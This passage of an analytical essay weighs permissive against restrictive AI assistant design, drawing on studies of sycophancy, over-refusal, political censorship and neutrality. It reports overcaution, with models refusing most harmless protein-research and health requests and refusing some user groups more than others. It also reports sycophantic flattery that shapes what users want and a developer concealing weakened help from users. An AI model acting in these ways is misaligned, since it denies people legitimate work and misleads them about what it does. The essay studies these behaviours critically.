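In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were more willing to use it again. It mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often, which may partly explain these results.

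The experiments recorded what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. They also compared one assistant with another, so part of the gap may come from the critical assistant talking people out of their first view. But that assistant would also be changing what people want. If one of these people then asked for help writing a cold letter to their sister, an assistant that complied would be acting on a wish it had helped create.

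Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar effects in real conversations. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025, to find those that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. With 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000.

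The risks were concentrated in personal matters. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with under 1 percent of those about software. In some of the personal conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word and advised how many hours to wait before sending them, and users seemed to send them unchanged. Signs that somebody had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 percent of all conversations. Some of these users regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, and made remarks such as "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret a message may never return to tell Claude.

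A defender of permissive assistants could object that "risk" is a loaded word for people getting what they asked for. Millions of people sign greeting cards with verses they didn't write, and nobody worries about their autonomy. The objection has some force, because users in most of the risky conversations were actively asking for verdicts and scripts. Sharma and colleagues agree that deference isn't harmful in itself, which is why they mostly measured the potential for harm. The classifier was also imperfect, although more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

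Users' approval was a poor guide to harm. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with at least a moderate risk received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average where users had acted against their values, often because they had noticed and regretted it. But it was above average where users had come to believe something false, since people can't mark an assistant down for a mistake they still believe. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply.

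Some users went further and gave up their own judgement. They called Claude "Master", asked its permission for ordinary decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. Simple deference doesn't work with these users, because if they do whatever the assistant recommends, and it recommends whatever they seem to want, a passing mood can turn into a plan without anyone deciding on it.

### When deference is respect

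Deference seems to count as respect when three conditions hold:

1. The matter is the user's to decide.
2. The user is informed and able to decide.
3. The assistant has not manufactured the wish.

The user with a real fiancé meets all three conditions, so writing the message respects them. The people who asked Grok to undress strangers failed the first. The fraud victim fails the second until somebody mentions the signs of fraud, and the patient on a heavy dose of morphine fails it until the drug wears off. A user fails the third if an assistant has spent an hour flattering them into cutting off their sister.

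Two of the conditions need refining. Some people don't want information, and forcing it on them would be disrespectful too. If the user says they have read about romance fraud and don't want to hear more, they have had the chance to be informed, and the assistant should drop the subject. The third condition also can't forbid all influence, since someone who asks how sailing works may end up wanting a boat. A wish is manufactured, in the objectionable sense, when it depends on flattery, pressure or concealment and the user would disown it if they saw how it came about, which is Christman's test again.

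Hill's deferential wife is a harder case. Suppose she has inherited money and asks an assistant to write to the bank to have all of it moved into her husband's account. The money is hers. She understands that she may never get it back, she is able to decide, and the assistant has not encouraged her. All three conditions hold, but the wish is really her husband's, and she has adopted it because she thinks a good wife should. The third condition would rule out compliance if the assistant had planted the idea in the same way, so it may seem arbitrary that the husband's influence doesn't count.

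The difference is that the assistant can defer to a wish somebody else has shaped, but not to one it created itself. Garnett argues that a woman like this may autonomously choose a deferential relationship, even though her life is then less her own. An assistant that refused her would add a company's authority to her husband's. But if he has threatened her, she isn't deciding freely, and if he has lied about why he wants the money, she doesn't know the facts. In either case, the same letter could help him steal from her. The assistant can't tell whether this has happened. It can mention that a joint account would let them share the money without her giving it up, and ask whether giving it up is what she wants for herself. If she says it is, and nothing suggests that she is afraid of him, the assistant should write the letter.

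## If no design is neutral, is there still a case for the permissive one?

A developer can give up the claim of neutrality and still defend an assistant that refuses nothing, but must then argue that permissiveness is a better value choice than the alternatives. There are serious arguments for this, and several count against how companies restrict their assistants today.

### Doubt and power

One argument for the permissive design is that nobody has shown that technology companies know better than their users how to live. If a company's values are mistaken, its refusals impose the mistake on everyone who uses its product, whereas an assistant that complies leaves each person to make their own mistakes.

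Doubt about values is a good reason for modesty, but that includes modesty from a developer who is confident that removing every limit is right. The amount of doubt also varies by subject. People disagree deeply about erotic fiction and hardly at all about helping someone poison a colleague. A company that is unsure of its values can therefore limit its refusals to requests that people of very different outlooks agree it should refuse, and prefer mistakes that someone can correct later. Restrictive companies often refuse much more than that, and they should give users a better reason than their staff's taste.

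The argument from power is stronger. A writer rejected by one editor can try hundreds of others. If most people come to read, write and do research through three or four assistants, a refusal that those assistants share will be much harder to get around. Guillaud (2026), in *De la difficulté à « faire dire non à l'IA »*, warns that the better AI becomes at refusing to do harm, the more effective it will be at stifling ideas. A government that wanted to suppress a subject could use the same mechanisms that already block requests about poison.

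But a company with a permissive assistant keeps most of this power, because it still chooses the training data and the defaults. Outside audits and real competitors would limit that power under either design.

### Whose interests do refusals serve?

Some refusals seem to follow the wishes of governments. The Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, asked ten commercial models for political criticism, such as pamphlets and limericks, on behalf of a user in Australia. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that the models were much more likely to criticise the authorities in countries such as Japan and Britain than in countries such as China and Thailand, which punish such criticism. Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles, but not against the king of Thailand. The board could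 not determine why. The models may have learned the pattern from their training data, or the companies may have weighed their legal risks.

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models from 2024 about 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Two Russian models refused most often in Russian and when asked about people born in Russia. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often when asked about people born in China. Google's Gemini, with its default filters, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries, so the pattern isn't confined to models from authoritarian states.

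It can be hard to tell political censorship from ordinary caution. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) propose a test. They take a politically sensitive request, strip it down to its topics and ask the model whether it can answer questions about them. A model that still refuses is avoiding the subject itself, since nothing harmful is left in the request. They found some censorship of this kind in most of the seven models they tested.

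Companies have interests of their own. Anthropic limited how well Claude helped with building advanced language models, and originally wrote in its report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" (quoted in *System Card*, a Hacker News discussion from June 2026). It gave the safety reason that recent models can speed up AI development, but also mentioned its existing ban on using Claude to build competing models. Anthropic later revised its description of these limits.

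The safety reason for the limit may be sincere, but the limit also brings a commercial advantage, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the decision. Hiding the limit makes the problem worse, because users who get deliberately weaker help don't know to look elsewhere.

This evidence is a good reason to distrust unexplained refusals but a weaker reason to remove them all, because a model can serve a government's interests without refusing anything. Noels and colleagues also counted silent omissions, where a model left out an accusation or achievement that at least 80 percent of the models mentioned. The Chinese assistant Wenxiaoyan seldom refused questions about Chinese politicians but had a high rate of omissions, although this comparison is based on small numbers. Similarly, Ko's uncensored Qwen discussed 1989 freely but often used the Chinese government's wording.

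### Inquiry and fiction

Mill gave the classic defence of open discussion in *On Liberty*. An opinion that people want to silence may be true, or may contain a part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if it is entirely false, people who never hear the correct view challenged soon hold it as a prejudice and forget the reasons for it. An assistant that refuses to make the best case for an unpopular policy deprives its users of these benefits.

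Mill also distinguished an opinion from what someone does by expressing it. He thought newspapers should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law may punish a person who tells this to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. This suggests that an assistant should treat no opinion or subject as off limits in itself, though it may refuse some requests within a subject. Open inquiry includes the history of chemical weapons but not a recipe for making one. Mill's defence also requires disagreement. An assistant that never refuses a request but flatters everyone would be a poor aid to inquiry, because its users would seldom hear opposing views.

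Fiction needs similar freedom, a point Hartford made about novelists writing villains. A filter that reacts to single words can't distinguish a fictional scene from a real plan. According to The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), users complained that an August update had made the Gemini app block harmless stories and even a question about formatting a document. The site is anonymous and complaints don't show how common the problem is, but users have made similar complaints about chatbots for years.

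A person can also present a request for working instructions as a scene in a novel. An assistant can usually write the scene and leave out the technical detail, which few readers would miss. A detective story, for example, can have a convincing poisoner without giving the correct dose.

### The cost of refusing too much

Researchers began to measure over-refusal systematically in 2023 with XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions, many of which sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Current results depend heavily on the subject. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal for Fable 5 on matters such as users' wellbeing and political bias. *Health-ORSC-Bench* tested 30 models on 31,920 harmless health prompts close to the boundary of what is safe, and found that models tuned for safety often refused up to 80 percent of the hardest ones.

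The most detailed recent figures come from biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 research requests about designing and analysing proteins. The requests came in sets of three, which described the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and one from the most tightly controlled microbes and toxins. A separate set of 15 requests openly aimed at harm. The table shows the share of requests that each of six models refused.

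| Model | Harmless protein | Most tightly controlled | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

The first three models refused most of the legitimate work on harmless proteins. That is a serious problem when a model runs a chain of research steps, because one refusal stops the whole chain. Anthropic's model also refused more of the harmless requests than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, which refused 33.3 percent of them. Opus 4.6 already refused every request in the most tightly controlled group, so the newer model's extra refusals blocked nothing new in that group.

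Weidener and colleagues work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, that may have a commercial interest in models that refuse less. Another company, LatchBio, found something similar. Its *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that 16 combinations of model and software refused between 7 and 74 percent of routine tasks, and that many refused routine tasks at least as often as tasks that concealed a hazard. Some refusals of harmless work are deliberate. In its report on Fable 5.1, Anthropic accepts that its filters will "continue to block some benign or borderline uses" because the model has become more capable in cybersecurity.

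Permissive developers are right that these costs are large and easy to overlook. A harmful answer can make headlines, while a biologist who loses an afternoon to refusals probably won't. But the same table shows that a model can refuse harmful requests and still be useful. Grok 4.20 refused all of the openly harmful requests and hardly any of the harmless ones. Mistral Large 3 was slightly more convenient for legitimate researchers, but it complied with 74 of the 75 openly harmful requests.

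*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) also found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. It tested 21 downloadable models, many of them small or old. One small Qwen model had low rates of both, refusing 0.8 percent of harmless requests and giving harmful answers to 0.16 percent of toxic ones. Airavata, an Indian model, had much higher rates, at 40.7 and 11.7 percent.

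When a model can't tell a malicious user from a legitimate one, whether it should refuse depends on how likely and how serious the possible harms are. Let *p* be the chance that a request is malicious, *H* the extra harm that the assistant's help would make possible, and *C* the harm a refusal does to a legitimate user. Refusing does less damage on average when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious. Refusing then does less damage if *H* is a million times *C*, but complying does less if *H* is only a thousand times *C*. A developer whose model refuses nothing assumes that *pH* is always less than (1 − *p*)*C*. This is plausible for almost everything people ask, but not for help with a pandemic virus. A restrictive company makes the opposite mistake when it ignores *C*, which falls on users rather than on the company.

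### Who gets refused?

Over-refusal also affects some people more than others. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) put the same political survey questions to models on behalf of invented users. Llama 4 Scout refused 13.5 percent of the time when the user was conservative and 3.1 percent when the user was liberal. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5 and 16.2 percent of the time, respectively, and refused least often when the user had no stated leaning. It also refused 72 percent of questions on abortion but 2.5 percent on Ukraine. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4 percent overall, with no comparable gap. The models had to pick a rating on a five-point scale, so some of these may be refusals to take a position rather than to give information.

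Models also refuse more often for some other groups. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had an older Llama model answer a questionnaire about stigma as invented people. The model refused at least once in three attempts for 61.2 percent of the personas who had not finished high school, compared with 4.2 percent of those with some college education. It also refused far more often for personas who were very religious or aged 15 to 18. These groups overlap, and some caution with minors may be intended. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that false refusals rose when a prompt stated a social identity. For a Black persona, some models never refused, while others refused 40 percent of the time.

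Refusals meant to protect a group can silence its members. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a Llama model that declined to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Across the models, protection was often strong for well-known racial and religious groups and weaker for disabled people.

A model that never refuses can't refuse conservatives more often than liberals, which is a real advantage in what Patten calls neutrality of treatment. But its answers can still treat the two groups unequally. GPT-6 Luna refused almost nobody, yet the answers it gave liberal and conservative users to the same questions differed by an average of 0.68 points on the five-point scale, each time leaning towards the user's politics.

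### Many assistants, or permissive ones?

Noels and colleagues conclude that the world needs models from different regions and outlooks, including open models, as well as rules against monopolies. This would address much of the worry about power, but it is different from making any particular assistant permissive. Hartford's idea of a model for every group also calls for variety, and many of those models would refuse some requests. A Catholic assistant and a secular one, each with clearly stated limits, could serve pluralism better than ten permissive assistants that were trained on much the same text and lean the same way.

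Variety also has drawbacks. Users may choose the assistant that agrees with them and never hear another view. A biologist, for example, might find it harder to switch if the strictest assistant is also the most capable.

Most importantly, offering a variety of assistants works only for decisions that are the user's to make. Someone who finds one company's assistant too prudish can switch to another without harming anyone. But if a stranger wants to turn a woman's photograph into a fake nude, refusals from nine assistants do little to protect her when a tenth complies. Limits that protect other people have to apply to every assistant, and law is better suited than competition to ensure that.

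### Getting closer to neutrality

Developers can still try to come closer to neutrality. Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that complete neutrality is impossible, partly because even inaction favours the stronger side. But they cite Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight techniques for approximating it, rating each on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and users' control. Some techniques apply to a single answer, some to a whole system and one to all the AI models in use.

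| Level | Technique | What it involves | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | Declining the question | Usefulness, control |
| Answer | Avoidance | Giving related information without a direct answer | Clarity, control |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Answer | Output transparency | Giving a slanted answer and labelling the slant | Safety, fairness |
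| System | Uniform neutrality | Giving much the same answer whoever is asking | Control |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Giving users a model that shares their outlook | Safety, fairness |
| System | System transparency | Disclosing how the whole system leans | Safety, fairness |
| All models | Neutrality through diversity | Having many models that differ | Safety, clarity |

Refusal is on the list because a model that declines a political question takes no side in its answer. But Fisher and colleagues warn that refusing only one side's questions biases the system as a whole, as the Oversight Board seems to have found. Refusing can also keep a minority from learning its rights. Presenting every view instead can overload readers and make a weak position look as credible as a strong one.

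No technique does well on all five criteria. Uniform neutrality comes closest, but the models that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested clearly lack it. A permissive assistant that adapts to each user resembles reflective neutrality, which gives people control but reduces fairness and safety.

The ratings don't provide a way to recognise a fair answer. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a test called maximum equal approval. Researchers show people on each side an answer to a disputed question and ask whether it fairly includes their view, among others. The best answer is the one with the highest approval among those that both sides approve of at the same rate.

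Suppose 85 percent of one side and 15 percent of the other approve of one answer, 40 percent of each side approve of a second, and 60 percent of each approve of a third. The third is the most neutral. A natural way to apply the test is to compare the lower of each answer's two approval rates and choose the answer for which it is highest. Under this rule, an answer with 70 and 65 percent approval is also preferable to one with 60 and 60. A strict demand for equality would favor the 60 and 60 answer, even though both sides like the other one better.

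Stray rejects the simpler goal of an AI that never changes anyone's mind, because such an AI would have to hide good arguments. Stray's test allows persuasion as long as both sides think the presentation was fair. It also makes neutrality measurable, while companies that claim to be fair, whether permissive or restrictive, usually offer no way to measure it.

Someone has to decide which positions count as sides, and that is difficult. Stray would include positions that many people hold, but thinks an assistant needn't defend a flat earth whenever someone asks about its shape. In the most bitter disputes, people tend to see even careful accounts as biased, so the best possible answer might satisfy only 20 percent of each side. The test also covers only what an assistant says about a dispute, not whether it should carry out a request. For the savings request, it could show whether prudent and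 devoted people both find the wording of a fraud warning fair, but not whether the assistant should write the message.

An answer can also look neutral and be wrong. Rogers and Zhang had used GPT-3.5 to sort Chinese social media posts about the war in Ukraine, and it labelled as neutral many posts that specialists recognised as pro-Russian. In *A bias towards neutrality?* (2025), they repeated the task with four other models and found that those with stronger guardrails against bias leaned more towards the neutral label. A reader who relied on such a model would underestimate how much propaganda the posts contained.

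### An official definition

The United States government has adopted its own definition of neutrality. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers language models that federal agencies buy. It requires these models to be truthful and nonpartisan, and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and obtain documents from suppliers about how their models work.

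There is a reasonable case for such a rule. Citizens of every party pay for the government's software, and Patten's argument from fairness applies more strongly to a state than to a company. The rule also allows judgements that users can see, which is close to what Fisher and colleagues call transparency.

But the order's only named example of a dogma is an idea that one side of American politics defends and the other attacks. A model that avoids the assumptions behind diversity programmes will seem partisan to people who think the programmes correct an existing unfairness, and neutral to people who think they are unfair. Stray's test would require both groups to approve of the model's answers at similar rates. The order doesn't, so a supplier could comply with it and still deliver a model that leans. The word "intentionally" also exempts leanings that nobody planned, such as Bolt's in Simplified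 Chinese.

### Four designs compared

If every design involves values, it makes sense to ask who decides, who suffers when the decision is wrong, and who is owed a reason. The table compares the permissive and restrictive designs with two others. A user-configurable assistant lets users set its limits and warnings in advance. An inform-then-comply assistant tells users what they may not know and then does what they ask.

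| Design | Who decides | Who bears the errors | What needs justifying, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | The user, for each request | Users who are deceived or in crisis, and third parties | Silence and help with harm, to the people who get hurt |
| Restrictive | The company | Users with legitimate requests | Each kind of refusal, to the users it stops |
| User-configurable | The user in advance, from the company's options | People who never open the settings, or whose settings no longer suit them | The defaults and the fixed limits, to everyone who lives with them |
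| Inform-then-comply | The user, after the company chooses what to mention | Users who ignore a good warning or sit through a needless one, and third parties | The choice of facts, to users who get a warning and to users who don't |

For the savings request, inform-then-comply has the best balance of errors, because a needless warning does so little harm. The company still influences users by choosing which facts to mention and how to phrase them, but users can ignore what it tells them. Configuration works better for people who know themselves well, such as the recovering gambler, and helps least with dangers that people don't expect.

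Inform-then-comply fails when the request harms someone else. Telling a user that the woman in a photograph would object, and then digitally undressing her anyway, does not protect her. Letting users configure that limit would be no better, since the right to refuse is hers. Inform-then-comply and user-configurable designs therefore both need some fixed refusals, and so does a permissive design if its developer accepts that other people have rights.

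Developers of the four designs face unequal pressure to justify them. A user who meets an open refusal knows about it and can ask why or complain, so restrictive companies hear constantly about their mistakes. The victim of a fraud may never learn that the assistant could have warned them, and the woman in the photograph may not know which assistant altered it. A permissive developer will therefore receive too few complaints to reflect its mistakes, and has to seek out the people it owes an explanation.
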